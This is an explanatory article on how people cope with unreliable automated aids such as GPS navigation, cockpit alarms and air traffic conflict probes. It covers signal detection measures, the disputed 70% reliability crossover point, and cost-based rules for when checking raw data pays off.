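# Can people work safely with unreliable automation if they can check the raw data or know its limits?

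## Unreliable aids and the two remedies: raw data and training

An automated aid is any system that detects, diagnoses, predicts or recommends while a person makes the final decision. Examples include cockpit alarms, diagnostic software, forecasts, collision warnings in cars and AI advisers. Aids make mistakes because they infer the state of the world from noisy or incomplete information, and the person who acts on their output is responsible for the result. Most research on how people cope with these mistakes comes from the study of human-automation interaction in aviation, air traffic control, process control and military simulation. Two remedies recur in this research. Users can check the raw data, meaning evidence that lets them judge a case independently of the aid's output, or they can learn through training what the aid can and cannot do.

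Satellite navigation in Death Valley National Park, in the Californian desert, is a simple example of an unreliable aid. In the summer of 2009 a mother and her son went camping there for one night and got stuck on an abandoned mining road. Rescuers reached them after five days; the mother survived, but her son died. Her use of a GPS unit apparently played a part, according to National Parks Traveler's *Heat Claims the Life of Boy Stranded for Five Days* (2009), and she seems to have carried no maps. A year later Donna Cooper, who lived nearby in Nevada, asked her GPS device for the shortest way home from a day trip. It directed the car along tracks that led nowhere, and a helicopter found the party after three days. The park ranger Charlie Callagan suspected old map data, and NPR's *The GPS* (2011) describes a road on one device's screen that had probably not existed for 40 years. Callagan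 and an employee of the navigation company TomTom later changed or deleted more than 150 roads in the company's maps of the park.

McBride, Rogers and Fisk (2013), in *Understanding human management of automation errors*, point out that a paper map would have let the drivers verify the directions. The map would have needed enough detail, however. Cooper looked at a road atlas, saw that it showed only the park's main roads, and turned to the device instead. McBride and colleagues divide managing an aid's errors into detecting, understanding and correcting them. After hours of driving in circles, Cooper had good reason to suspect an error but no means of correcting it.

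Similar accidents happen elsewhere. In *Understanding “Death by GPS”*, Lin, Kuehl and colleagues (2017) gathered 158 news reports of serious incidents involving navigation devices. Missing information about roads, such as their surface or condition, contributed to more than 24% of them. News reports favour striking cases, so the collection can't be used to estimate how often navigation goes wrong. Such incidents have continued since the study. In July 2023, according to the National Park Service, visitors to Death Valley got lost while navigating by GPS, drove back and forth on a gravel road for about three hours and then got stuck in mud on a salt flat.

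### Four outcomes in a hundred cases

To say how unreliable an aid is, researchers usually borrow from signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions under uncertainty. It applies most easily to an aid with only two outputs, alarm and silence. The event that the aid looks for is either there or not, which makes four outcomes. An alarm is a hit if the event is there and a false alarm if it is not. Silence is a miss if the event is there and a correct rejection if it is not. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, a dissertation from the University of Michigan, works through an example of 100 cases, 40 of which contain the event:

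| | Event present | Event absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid gives an alarm | 32 hits | 24 false alarms | 56 |
| Aid stays silent | 8 misses | 36 correct rejections | 44 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

Five measures follow from these numbers:

- Hit rate, the share of events that set off an alarm: 32 / (32 + 8) = 0.80
- Correct-rejection rate, the share of non-events that leave the aid silent: 36 / (36 + 24) = 0.60
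- Positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alarms that are true: 32 / (32 + 24) = 0.57
- Negative predictive value (NPV), the share of silences that are correct: 36 / (36 + 8) = 0.82
- Reliability, the share of all cases in which the aid is right: (32 + 36) / 100 = 0.68

The hit rate and the correct-rejection rate start from the state of the world, which an engineer can control in a test. A user starts from whether the alarm has sounded and has to judge what that means. PPV and NPV measure how likely an alarm, or the absence of one, is to be correct. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, assume that people can form a roughly accurate picture of these two values from experience, but not of the underlying technical properties. This is plausible, since a user who wanted to know the hit rate would have to count all the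 events that passed without an alarm.

Reliability is an average of PPV and NPV, weighted by how often the aid alarms and how often it stays silent, so two aids with the same reliability can make different kinds of errors. With the same 40 events and 60 non-events, an aid that catches every event but raises 32 false alarms has a reliability of 0.68. So does an aid that never raises a false alarm but misses 32 of the 40 events. Users can trust the first aid's silences but should doubt its alarms, whereas they can trust the second aid's alarms but should doubt its silences.

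Designers can partly choose whether an aid produces more misses or more false alarms. Signal detection theory separates an aid's sensitivity, its ability to tell events from non-events, from its criterion, the threshold at which it gives an alarm. Sensitivity, written d′, is z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. For the aid in the table, the false-alarm rate is 24 / 60 = 0.40, and d′ is 0.84 + 0.25, or about 1.09. A d′ of zero would mean the aid did no better than chance. The criterion, c, is minus half the sum of the same two z-values, here about −0.29, and a negative value means the aid is biased towards giving an alarm. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms, and reducing both requires better sensors or better algorithms.

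### Why most alarms for rare events are false

The table assumes that 40% of cases contain the event. Few real hazards are so common. The effect of rarity follows from Bayes' theorem, with b for the base rate, meaning the share of cases in which the event is present:

PPV = (hit rate × b) / (hit rate × b + false-alarm rate × (1 − b))

With the hit rate fixed at 0.80 and the false-alarm rate at 0.40, only the base rate changes in the following rows:

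| Base rate | PPV | NPV | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| 10% | 0.18 | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| 1% | 0.02 | 0.997 | 0.60 |

At a base rate of 1%, about 49 of every 50 alarms are false, even though the aid itself has not changed. When events are rare, there are so many non-events that even a modest error rate among them produces far more false alarms than hits. When the aid gives no alarm, however, it is now almost always right.

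Even a very accurate aid will give mostly false alarms if the event it detects is rare enough. If an aid catches 99% of events, raises a false alarm in only 1% of non-events, and the event occurs once in 1,000 cases, then 100,000 cases will produce 99 hits and 999 false alarms. The aid is right 99% of the time, but about 91% of its alarms are false. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, argued that collisions are so rare that even a sensitive car warning system with few false alarms will mostly sound when no collision is coming. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, note that a low base rate increases false alarms further if designers also have to keep the miss rate low.

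Schuler notes that laboratory studies usually make the event far more common than it is in the field, because an experiment in which it rarely occurs yields little data. A reliability figure from the laboratory therefore applies to a cockpit or a control room only if the base rate is the same there.

### Compliance, reliance and trust

Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, separates two forms of response to an aid. Compliance is acting when the aid gives an alarm, and reliance is refraining from action while it is silent. The term "dependence" covers both. A nurse who goes to the bedside at every beep of a monitor is complying with it, and one who stays away as long as it is quiet is relying on it.

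The distinction matters because false alarms and misses should affect users differently. False alarms should reduce compliance, so that people respond late or not at all, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. Misses should reduce reliance. A user who expects misses has to keep watching the raw data while the alarm is silent, and Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) explain in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* that this takes attention away from other work. They also doubt that the two effects are fully separate, since frequent false alarms may also lead people to watch the data while the alarm is silent.

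Trust differs from dependence in that it is an attitude rather than a behaviour. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define it as the expectation that an agent, human or automated, will help someone reach a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. (They call the behaviour "reliance", as do many papers on AI, which can be confused with Meyer's narrower use of the term.) Trust influences dependence but does not determine it, because workload and confidence in one's own skill also matter. A pilot may trust an aid but have no time to engage it, or decide that engaging it isn't worth the effort. Someone who has little trust in an aid may still follow it because other work leaves no time for an alternative. Studies therefore need to measure the two separately, usually trust through ratings and dependence through a record of what people did. A remedy that raises the ratings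 may not change the behaviour, and higher trust should not be counted as a success in itself, because the aid may not deserve it.

Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, call overreliance on automation misuse, and its neglect or underuse disuse. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in after the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In the example of disuse, operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Parasuraman and Riley consider false alarms a common cause of disuse, and often blame designers who set the balance between false alarms and misses without considering the base rate.

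A person who often accepts wrong output is not necessarily misusing the aid. With a PPV of 0.57, acting on every alarm means acting needlessly 24 times in the example, which may be sensible if a missed event is a fire. Schuler takes a stricter test from work by Dzindolet and colleagues, in which misuse is trusting an aid that is less accurate than the unaided person, and disuse is distrusting one that is more accurate. This comparison leads to the idea of a crossover point, a reliability below which people do worse with the aid than without it.

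### How much of the work the aid takes over

What a user can check depends on which part of the work is automated. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, distinguish four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. A car's navigation device covers the first three. It receives satellite signals and stores a map, works out where the car is, and selects a route. The driver still steers, though a self-driving car would do that too. Alarms and diagnostic tools belong mainly to the analysis stage. They indicate what seems to be happening and leave the choice of action to a person.

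According to the same paper, automation changes human activity and does not merely replace it. A driver who used to plan the route now supervises a plan, which requires different information. Raw data belong to the first stage, before any interpretation. If the aid also gathers the data, checking them may not reveal its errors, because the user may see only what the aid has gathered. The map on the screen in Death Valley came from the same database as the route, so a driver who compared the two would have found that they agreed. A check needs a source that does not share the fault, such as a current paper map or the view through the windscreen.

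### What each remedy can do

Raw data help with the case at hand. Alarm researchers often call them alarm validity information, and users can get them from a photograph, a video feed or a walk to the machine. Sometimes they do not exist. Manzey and colleagues mention remote smoke detectors and in-flight icing alerts, where the user can only comply with the alarm or ignore it. Where raw data do exist, the user can also cross-check, which means consulting the data before accepting or rejecting the output. Manzey and colleagues describe the decision in two steps. If the alarms seem almost always right or almost always wrong, people will probably follow or ignore them without checking. Otherwise, they look at the data first and then decide, which takes some time and attention away from other work.

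In the example of 100 cases, a user who checked all 56 alarms and read the data perfectly would reject the 24 false ones. The 8 misses would remain, since nothing prompts a check when the aid is silent. To find them, the user would also have to check the data in the 44 cases without an alarm. The method's strength is that the user doesn't need to know why the aid fails. A driver with a good map can spot a wrong turn whether the navigation aid has an old database or has lost its signal.

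Training changes the user's expectations. It can show where false alarms cluster, though not whether a particular alarm is false. Suppose that 20 of the 24 false alarms, and only 2 of the 32 hits, occur in fog. Then an alarm has a PPV of 2 / 22, or 0.09, in fog and 30 / 34, or 0.88, in clear weather. To an untrained user the aid seems mediocre, with a PPV of 0.57, while a trained user knows that it is good except in fog and can depend on it accordingly. Lee and See use the term specificity for this kind of trust, which attaches to particular functions or modes of a system instead of the whole.

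Training should correct wrong estimates. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) attributes misuse and disuse partly to people misjudging how useful the aid or the manual alternative is, or not noticing that they have an alternative. A general reminder that machines err is unlikely to be enough. Navigation devices have long started up with a warning to pay attention to the surroundings, and Lin and colleagues regard such blanket warnings as ineffective. The warning is the same on a motorway and a mining track, so it gives drivers no reason to behave differently on the track.

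The remedies can also support each other. The user who knows about the fog can check only the 22 alarms that sound in it, and will catch 20 of the 24 false ones for well under half the effort of checking every alarm. The National Park Service's *Directions* for Death Valley combine the remedies similarly. They warn that GPS navigation to remote places like the park is notoriously unreliable, and tell travellers to carry up-to-date road maps and check the GPS directions against them. This advice assumes that drivers will open the map while the device still seems to be working. Complacency (checking less than the aid's error rate warrants) or automation bias (following wrong advice, or doing nothing because no prompt came) can keep them from doing so.

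## How unreliable an aid can be before it does harm

Researchers usually place the crossover point, below which an aid does harm, at a reliability of about 0.70. The number comes from Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon, who pooled earlier experiments in *The benefits of imperfect diagnostic automation* (2007). *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025) still cited their work for a critical threshold of 70 to 75%. If the number held for aids in general, a designer could decide whether to install an aid by comparing its reliability with 0.70. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tried something like this with an air traffic control tool in 2012, and the attempt exposed most of the figure's weaknesses.

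### Where the figure of 0.70 comes from

Wickens and Dixon collected experiments that compared people working with an imperfect aid to people working without one. They report 20 studies in their abstract, but Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) count 16 in the FAA report *Separation Management*. Many of the studies tested aids at several levels of reliability, or measured both speed and accuracy, so together they yielded 35 comparisons. Most were about the task the aid was meant to help with, and some were about other work people had to do at the same time.

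Wickens and Dixon gave each comparison an impact score of 1 if people did significantly better with the aid, −1 if they did significantly worse, and 0 if the difference was not statistically significant. A few comparisons scored 2 or −2. For example, if people did worse with an aid of 0.8 reliability than with none, and worse still with one of 0.6, the second aid scored −2. Wickens and Dixon then fitted a straight line to predict the scores from reliability. The line rose with reliability and crossed zero at 0.70, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.63 to 0.77.

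Scores of this kind lose information. Statistical significance depends partly on the number of participants, so a harmful aid in a small study may score 0 and a barely useful one in a large study may score 1.

The criteria for including a study matter more for remedies. Users had to have all the raw data they needed, and the aid could not use any information that they lacked. Each study had to include a condition in which people worked from the raw data alone, and had to report enough to calculate the aid's reliability. Users also had to have experienced the aid's errors in training, or at least been told that it was not perfectly reliable.

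The figure of 0.70 therefore applies to people who already had both remedies, at least in a weak form, since they could check the aid against raw data and knew that it made mistakes. The pool includes no users who lacked raw data or believed the aid was perfect, so it cannot show how much either remedy adds. It also cannot show the effect of thorough training, because a study could qualify with a single sentence of warning.

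### The FAA's reanalysis

The FAA wanted to know whether its Conflict Probe, which predicts when aircraft will come too close, was accurate enough to appear on controllers' radar displays. Rein and colleagues looked for a minimum standard in the literature. They used the same inclusion criteria as Wickens and Dixon but kept only nine of the 16 studies, mainly because the others had no comparable unaided condition or had averaged the results of several aids. They then added three other studies, for a total of 34 comparisons from 12 studies.

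They also replaced the impact score with Cohen's d, which is the difference between the aided and unaided averages divided by the standard deviation of performance. A positive d means that people did better with the aid. By convention 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a moderate one and 0.8 a large one. The best-fitting line was:

d = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64

| Reliability | Predicted effect (d) |
|---|---|
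| 0.6 | −0.37 |
| 0.7 | 0.34 |
| 0.8 | 1.05 |
| 0.9 | 1.76 |

The line crosses zero at 4.64 / 7.11, or 0.65, which is close to the earlier figure. But the uncertainty is much larger. Rein and colleagues drew a million random samples from their 34 comparisons and fitted a line to each. The 95% interval for the crossover point ran from 0.39 to 0.72. No aid in the data was less than 60% reliable, so there may be no crossover in the range the experiments tested. Even this interval may be too narrow, because the resampling treats the comparisons as independent, although several often come from one study.

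Reliability explained 24% of the variation in the effects. Part of that depended on two results from an artificial visual search task, in which novices with a 95% reliable aid improved by about six standard deviations. Without these two results, reliability explained 13% and the crossover point moved to 0.62.

### Two studies account for all the harm

Nine of the 34 effects are negative, and only four of those are statistically significant. All nine come from two studies by the same research group: a drone simulation by Dixon and Wickens, and the experiment by Dixon and colleagues on false alarms and misses. In the other ten studies, no aid made people perform worse on average. Rein and colleagues acknowledge that those ten studies alone would give no crossover point.

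The same two studies also supply every comparison in which the aid was less than 67% reliable, so the effect of low reliability cannot be separated from the effect of the group's methods, particularly the heavy workload it imposed. None of the 22 comparisons in which the aided task was a person's only or main task is negative, though some involve quite poor aids. With a 67% reliable aid, people in one visual search task improved by about three standard deviations, while the performance of certified air traffic controllers in another study barely changed (d = 0.07).

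Dixon and colleagues found that an unreliable aid could make people perform worse than they would with no aid. Their participants used a joystick to track a moving target while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read, and had to report when its value left a safe range. Two of the groups had an aid that sounded an alert for these failures and was right in 48 of 80 trials. Participants knew that the aid was imperfect and which kind of error it made, and the screen showed them after every trial whether they had been right. People without an aid detected failures with a sensitivity (d′) of 3.03. With an aid that raised many false alarms, sensitivity fell to 2.04 and the average response time rose from 0.82 to 1.91 seconds. With an aid that missed many failures, sensitivity was 2.61, which did not differ significantly from the unaided result.

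Rein and colleagues list these as effects on non-primary tasks, but the instructions gave both tasks equal priority, so the losses can't be dismissed as neglect of a less important task. However, the groups had only about eight people each, and the false-alarm-prone aid sounded in 80% of the trials in which nothing was wrong. The experiment shows that a poor aid can do harm under a heavy load, but it doesn't establish how unreliable an aid must be to do harm in other settings.

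Monfort (2017), in *Performance, trust, and workload in an automation-aided visual search task*, raised a similar objection when considering aids that help soldiers identify vehicles. The 70% threshold combines results from very different studies, and Monfort argued that it should be examined further before anyone applied it to target search.

### Reliability depends on which cases count

Even a well-established threshold would be hard to apply, because an aid's reliability depends on how many easy cases are counted. The aid in the earlier example was right in 68 of 100 cases. If the test had included 300 more cases in which obviously nothing was wrong, and the aid had stayed silent in all of them, its reliability would be 368 / 400, or 0.92. If the test had left out the 36 correct rejections, only the 32 hits would count as right, and its reliability would be 32 / 64, or 0.50. The same share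 of the aid's alarms would be correct in all three calculations.

The Conflict Probe, which looks up to 20 minutes ahead for conflicts between aircraft, is a real case of this problem. Engineers tested it on recorded traffic from the Washington control centre, shifting flights in time to create enough conflicts. They defined a conflict as two aircraft less than 5 nautical miles apart horizontally and less than 1,000 feet apart vertically. The test set of about 17,000 encounters included any pair that came within 25 nautical miles and 4,000 feet.

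When Rein and colleagues counted every encounter, the best of the 30 experimental runs had a reliability of 0.964, well above any proposed crossover point. When they gave the probe no credit for correct rejections, the best value was 0.192, below even the lower limit of 0.39. Neither method seems right, because the first credits the probe for staying silent about two aircraft 24 miles apart, which would hardly worry controllers, and the second gives it no credit for correctly ignoring a near-conflict, which is useful. Rein and colleagues concluded that controllers would have to help decide which encounters to count.

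Positive predictive value (PPV) avoids the problem because it doesn't include correct rejections. For the Washington data the best PPV was 0.198, or about four false alerts for every true one, compared with about nine before the improvements being tested. This ratio is easy to explain to a controller, but the literature offered no standard for judging it. In the 12 studies, neither PPV nor hit rate was reliably related to how much the aid helped. The false-alarm rate had a weak negative relationship with the benefit, but removing four influential results made the relationship positive.

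The same ambiguity affects the experiments behind the threshold. Some reported no correct rejections, while in others these made up as much as 95% of all events. One aid in an artificial detection task had a reliability of 95% although it caught only 40% of the events and most of its alarms were false. It makes little sense to put this aid on the same scale as one that was right in 95% of difficult cases, and a crossover point calculated from such a mixture is hard to apply to a new system.

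### How a bad aid can hurt someone who could ignore it

Users who have all the raw data could ignore a bad aid and do as well as they would without it. If they do worse, either they followed the aid when their own judgement would have been better, or the aid distracted them from the work.

Some simple arithmetic shows what this means for the crossover point. Let u be the user's accuracy without the aid and r the aid's reliability. Suppose that the user follows the aid in a share f of cases, with no idea which cases it gets right, and judges the rest alone:

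Accuracy with the aid = (1 − f) × u + f × r

Using an aid changes the user's accuracy by f × (r − u), where f is how often the user follows the aid, r is the aid's reliability and u is the user's accuracy when working alone. Following an aid therefore does harm whenever it is less reliable than the user, so the crossover point depends on the user and is not a constant. A novice who is right 60% of the time gains from following an aid that is right 70% of the time, while an expert who is right 95% of the time loses by following one that is right 90% of the time. Most of the experiments used people who were not experts in the task, and Rein and colleagues warn that even an aid that is right 80% or 90% of the time might harm experienced controllers who already perform at a high level.

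If dealing with the aid also takes attention, and so lowers accuracy by c, the crossover point rises to u + c / f. For example, a user who is right 80% of the time, follows the aid in half of the cases and loses 5 percentage points to distraction would need an aid with a reliability of 0.90 to be as accurate as they are without it.

Users who can tell good advice from bad do better than these formulas imply, because the cases in which they follow the aid are no longer random. An older analysis, *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (2013), makes this ability the central condition for considering an aid's advice at all. Considering it is worthwhile only for users who can identify the situations in which the aid, or their own unaided judgment, is likely to be wrong. Other users would do better to accept the advice routinely or ignore it routinely. The formula gives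 the same result, since the best value of f is 1 if the aid is more reliable than the user and 0 if it is less reliable. Users can acquire this ability through raw data or training.

Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, reach a similar conclusion from signal detection theory. They calculated the best sensitivity that a person and an alarm can achieve together if the person gives the alarm exactly the weight it deserves. For a human sensitivity d′H and an aid sensitivity d′A, the result is approximately:

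Best combined d′ = √(d′H² + d′A² − 0.3 × d′H × d′A)

An aid is most useful to someone of about the same ability. If the user and the aid each have a sensitivity of 1, together they reach about 1.3. An aid with half the user's sensitivity raises the total only from 1 to about 1.08. With an aid twice as sensitive as the user, the total is about 2.06, so the user adds almost nothing to the aid's own sensitivity of 2.

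Trusting a weak aid too much does more harm than trusting it too little. Too much trust pulls people's performance down towards the aid's, while too little only returns them to their unaided performance. With a strong aid, trusting it too little does more harm.

This explains why the false-alarm-prone aid in the experiment by Dixon and colleagues had so little to offer. Its d′ was about 1.4, less than half that of the unaided participants. Even perfect weighting could have raised their sensitivity only from 3.03 to about 3.1, while poor weighting could have lowered it considerably.

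There is evidence that people rely too little on good aids and too much on poor ones. Meyer and Kuchar review experiments in which people adjusted to the quality of a warning, but not enough. They gave good warnings too little weight and kept responding to warnings that carried no information. Wickens and Colcombe note that people may continue to depend on an aid whose reliability is below about 0.75, even if they would do better to ignore it. In the gauge experiment, participants accepted 35% of the false alarms, although the gauge was in front of them.

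Both unreliable aids also made participants track the target less accurately than people without an aid. Dixon and colleagues measured this in the seconds before any alert or failure, so participants were evidently watching the gauge when they should have been able to leave it to the aid. *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005) measured eye movements in a drone simulation and found that a 60% reliable aid that tended to miss failures also drew visual attention away from a surveillance task.

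How much an aid can contribute also depends on whether it has information that its user lacks. Meyer and Kuchar's formula assumes that the aid's errors are unrelated to the user's, and they point out that a shared source of information would shrink the benefit. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) analyzes what happens when people overlook this overlap and treat the aid's advice as new evidence. If the overlap is severe, the advice adds little, and the error of treating it as new can outweigh the gain. Wickens and Dixon included only studies in which the aid had no information beyond what the user could see, so they left out the aids that could perhaps help most, such as sensors that detect what a person cannot.

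### Users without raw data

The threshold does not apply to someone who has no raw data, because they could only guess without the aid. In the example of 100 cases, 40 of which contain the event, the best blind guess is to assume every time that nothing is wrong, which is right in 60 cases. Following the aid is right in 68, so an aid below the supposed crossover point still improves accuracy. But a person who could judge 80% of the cases correctly from raw data, such as a video feed, would lose accuracy by following the same aid blindly.

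When events are rare, accuracy is a poor guide to whether an aid is worth having. If only 1% of cases contain the event, the blind guess that there is no event is right 99% of the time but misses every event. The same aid is right only 60% of the time, but in 10,000 cases it would catch 80 of the 100 events and raise 3,960 false alarms. Responding to every alarm is worthwhile if one undetected event is worse than about 50 needless responses. This could be true of a fire in an empty building, but probably isn't true of a minor fault in a machine.

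### Newer experiments and syntheses

Experiments since 2020 support the view that the crossover point varies with the task and the design of the aid. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley gave people aids that were 60%, 85% or 96% reliable. The two better aids improved discrimination and the 60% aid did not. Yet the poorer the aid, the closer participants came to the best performance possible with it. The thesis *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* explains that as reliability falls, the best strategy gets closer to ignoring the aid, which is easier to do well than getting the full value from a good aid.

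*The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023) tested a 70% reliable AI system in a simulated factory inspection. When the system gave only a verdict, people made about as many errors as they did alone. They made fewer errors than in either of those conditions when it also gave explanations, which worked as visual cues. The system was equally reliable with and without explanations, so reliability alone did not determine whether it helped.

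Whether an unreliable aid does harm overall depends on how much people lose when it is wrong and how much they gain when it is right. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) reports that misleading AI advice lowered accuracy from 0.512 to 0.340 in an art task for non-experts, and from 0.510 to 0.439 in a dermatology task for professionals. If correct advice raises accuracy by g and wrong advice lowers it by l, the aid breaks even at a reliability of l / (g + l). With the art task's loss of 0.172, the break-even reliability would be 0.50 if correct advice produced an equal gain, and about 0.7 if the gain were only 0.07. Break-even reliability is therefore likely to be high where people already do well alone and correct advice can add little.

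No synthesis since 2020 seems to have improved on the figure of 0.70. The largest recent one instead compares the abilities of the person and the machine. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on people working with generative AI, which yielded 1,955 effect sizes. On average, people did better with the AI than without it by about half a standard deviation (g = 0.53, where g is a version of Cohen's d adjusted for small samples). The strongest predictor of a benefit was which of the two did better alone. People gained a lot from using the AI where it was stronger, but not where they were stronger themselves.

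The synthesis excluded rule-based aids and simple predictive models, so its results do not directly change a threshold based on cockpit alarms and collision warnings. Its comparison of stronger and weaker partners is also exploratory, and the results varied greatly between experiments. The pattern still fits the arithmetic if the crossover point is close to the user's own accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues also compared the combination with whichever partner did better alone, for the 171 effect sizes where they could, and found that the combination did worse by about a third of a standard deviation (g = −0.35).

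## When checking the raw data pays, and when people do it

A user who has the raw data can check it before deciding whether to follow an aid, though each check takes time and attention from other work. X. Jessie Yang, an engineer at the University of Michigan, derived a rule for when to check in a 2024 working paper. Schuler sets out the rule and compares it with how people behave. The rule weighs the effort of a check against the harm from the errors it would prevent. It implies that an aid saves work only if users can accept its alarms, or its silences, without checking the data.

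### The rule and its derivation

Let H be the value of a hit, M the cost of a miss, R the value of a correct rejection, F the cost of a false alarm and C the cost of a check. These terms refer here to what the user finally does, so a false alarm that the user catches in time costs only the check. The rule assumes that checking always reveals the truth. After an alarm, the user has three options with these expected values:

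- Check, then do what the data indicate: PPV × H + (1 − PPV) × R − C
- Act without checking: PPV × H − (1 − PPV) × F
- Ignore the alarm: (1 − PPV) × R − PPV × M

Subtracting the second line from the first shows that checking beats acting at once if (1 − PPV) × (R + F) is greater than C. The left side is the chance that the alarm is false, multiplied by what the user gains from finding that out. Subtracting the third line from the first shows that checking beats ignoring the alarm if PPV × (H + M) is greater than C. The user should therefore check if

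C / (H + M) < PPV < 1 − C / (R + F)

The user should ignore the alarm if PPV is below this range and act without checking if it is above. If checking is so burdensome that no PPV satisfies both conditions, the user should never check, and should act if PPV is above (R + F) / (H + M + R + F).

Schuler derives only the rule for alarms, but the same reasoning works for silence. The chance that silence hides an event is 1 − NPV, and finding the event is worth H + M, so the user should check a silence if

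NPV < 1 − C / (H + M)

There is also a lower limit, C / (R + F), below which the aid is wrong so often when silent that the user should act anyway, though few aids are that bad.

Doctors have used the same logic for decades. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer derived two such limits for the probability of disease. A doctor should neither test nor treat below the lower limit, and should treat without testing above the higher one. For someone using an alarm, the PPV replaces the probability of disease, and checking the raw data replaces the test.

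### An example with invented costs

The losses in this example are illustrative and don't come from any study. As in the earlier table, 40 of 100 cases contain the event. A miss loses 20, a false alarm 2, a check 0.5, and a correct outcome 0. The user should check alarms with a PPV between 0.5 / 20 = 0.025 and 1 − 0.5 / 2 = 0.75, and silences with an NPV below 1 − 0.5 / 20 = 0.975. Silence has to be far more trustworthy than an alarm before the user can accept it unchecked, because a miss loses ten times as much as a false alarm.

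Without an aid, the best policy is to check every case, at a cost of 50. Acting in every case without looking would cost 60 × 2 = 120, and never acting would cost 40 × 20 = 800. The following table compares three aids:

| Aid | Reliability | PPV | NPV | What the user should check | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | All 100 cases | 50 |
| 24 false alarms, no misses | 76% | 0.63 | 1.00 | 64 alarms | 32 |
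| 8 misses, no false alarms | 92% | 1.00 | 0.88 | 68 silences | 34 |
| 24 false alarms, 8 misses | 68% | 0.57 | 0.82 | All 100 cases | 50 |

The aid that is right in 76% of cases saves slightly more checking than the one that is right in 92%. The 76% aid is always correct when it gives no alarm, so the user can skip those 36 checks. The 92% aid lets the user skip only the 32 cases in which it gives an alarm. The 68% aid from the earlier table provides some information, but neither its alarms nor its silences are reliable enough to accept unchecked, so the user does as much checking as without it.

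If other work doubled the cost of a check in the example to 1, the upper limit for alarms would fall to 0.50. The user should then act on every alarm from the 68% aid without checking, and check only when it gives no alarm. Above a cost of about 1.8, no check would be worthwhile. A busy operator who stops checking may therefore be making a sensible choice.

The 68% aid can also become useful as events get rarer, and then useless again. If its hit rate and false-alarm rate stay the same but only 5% of cases contain the event, its NPV rises to 0.98, and the user can skip checking when there is no alarm. In 1,000 cases, checking the 420 alarms costs 210 and the 10 misses cost 200, for a total of 410, compared with 500 for checking everything. If only 1% of cases contain the event, the PPV drops to 0.02, which is below the lower limit. Ignoring the alarms then costs less than checking them, so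 the cry-wolf effect would be the right response, though a high enough cost per miss would reverse this conclusion.

### When the data are ambiguous

A photograph can be blurred, and a gauge can be hard to read. Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, give the limits for a medical test that makes errors, and these apply equally to a user who sometimes misreads the data. Let s be the share of real events that the check recognises and t the share of non-events that it recognises:

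Lower limit = ((1 − t) × (R + F) + C) / ((1 − t) × (R + F) + s × (H + M))

Upper limit = (t × (R + F) − C) / (t × (R + F) + (1 − s) × (H + M))

When s and t both equal 1, these are Yang's limits. If the user in the example misreads one case in ten of either kind, the limits become 0.04 and 0.34. The upper limit has fallen by more than half and is now below the 68% aid's PPV of 0.57, so the user should act on all of that aid's alarms and no longer check them.

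The reason is that checking the data would not change the decision. If the user checks all 56 alarms, the data will seem to show that nothing is wrong in about 25 cases: 21.6 of the 24 false alarms and 3.2 of the 32 true ones. In those cases, the chance of a real event is still 3.2 / 24.8, or 13%. *Derivation of No Treat-Test and Test-Treat Probability Thresholds* (Kohn, 2009) shows that, without any further test, acting is better when the probability of a real event exceeds the loss from acting needlessly divided by the sum of that loss and the loss from failing to act. Here that threshold is 2 / 22, or 9%. The user should therefore act whatever the data seem to show, and checking would only add to the losses.

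*Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) describes the same situation in a control room, where a sensor reports that a milk container is empty and ready for cleaning. Given the costs and probabilities in the example, the operator should start cleaning after every alert, even when the container seems to have milk in it, and so adds nothing to the decision. Access to raw data is no safeguard in such a case, because nothing the operator can see is strong enough evidence to outweigh the alert.

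A mediocre aid is also more useful when the raw data are ambiguous. When the data were clear, the 68% aid did not reduce the loss at all. When the user misreads one case in ten, the best policy without an aid is to act in every case, which gives a loss of 120. With the aid, the user can act on every alarm and check the raw data only when the aid is silent, which reduces the loss to about 93. This calculation assumes that the user's misreadings are unrelated to the aid's errors, as Böttcher and Felder assume for successive medical tests. If they were related, the reduction would be smaller.

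Assuming fixed error rates may make checking look less useful than it is. Most evidence varies in strength, and a user can require stronger evidence to dismiss an alarm that is probably true than one that is probably false. Mungan shows in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that the standard limits don't account for this flexibility, so they recommend testing over too narrow a range. An operator who can tell a sharp image from a vague one should therefore check more often than the limits of 0.04 and 0.34 suggest.

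### How often people check

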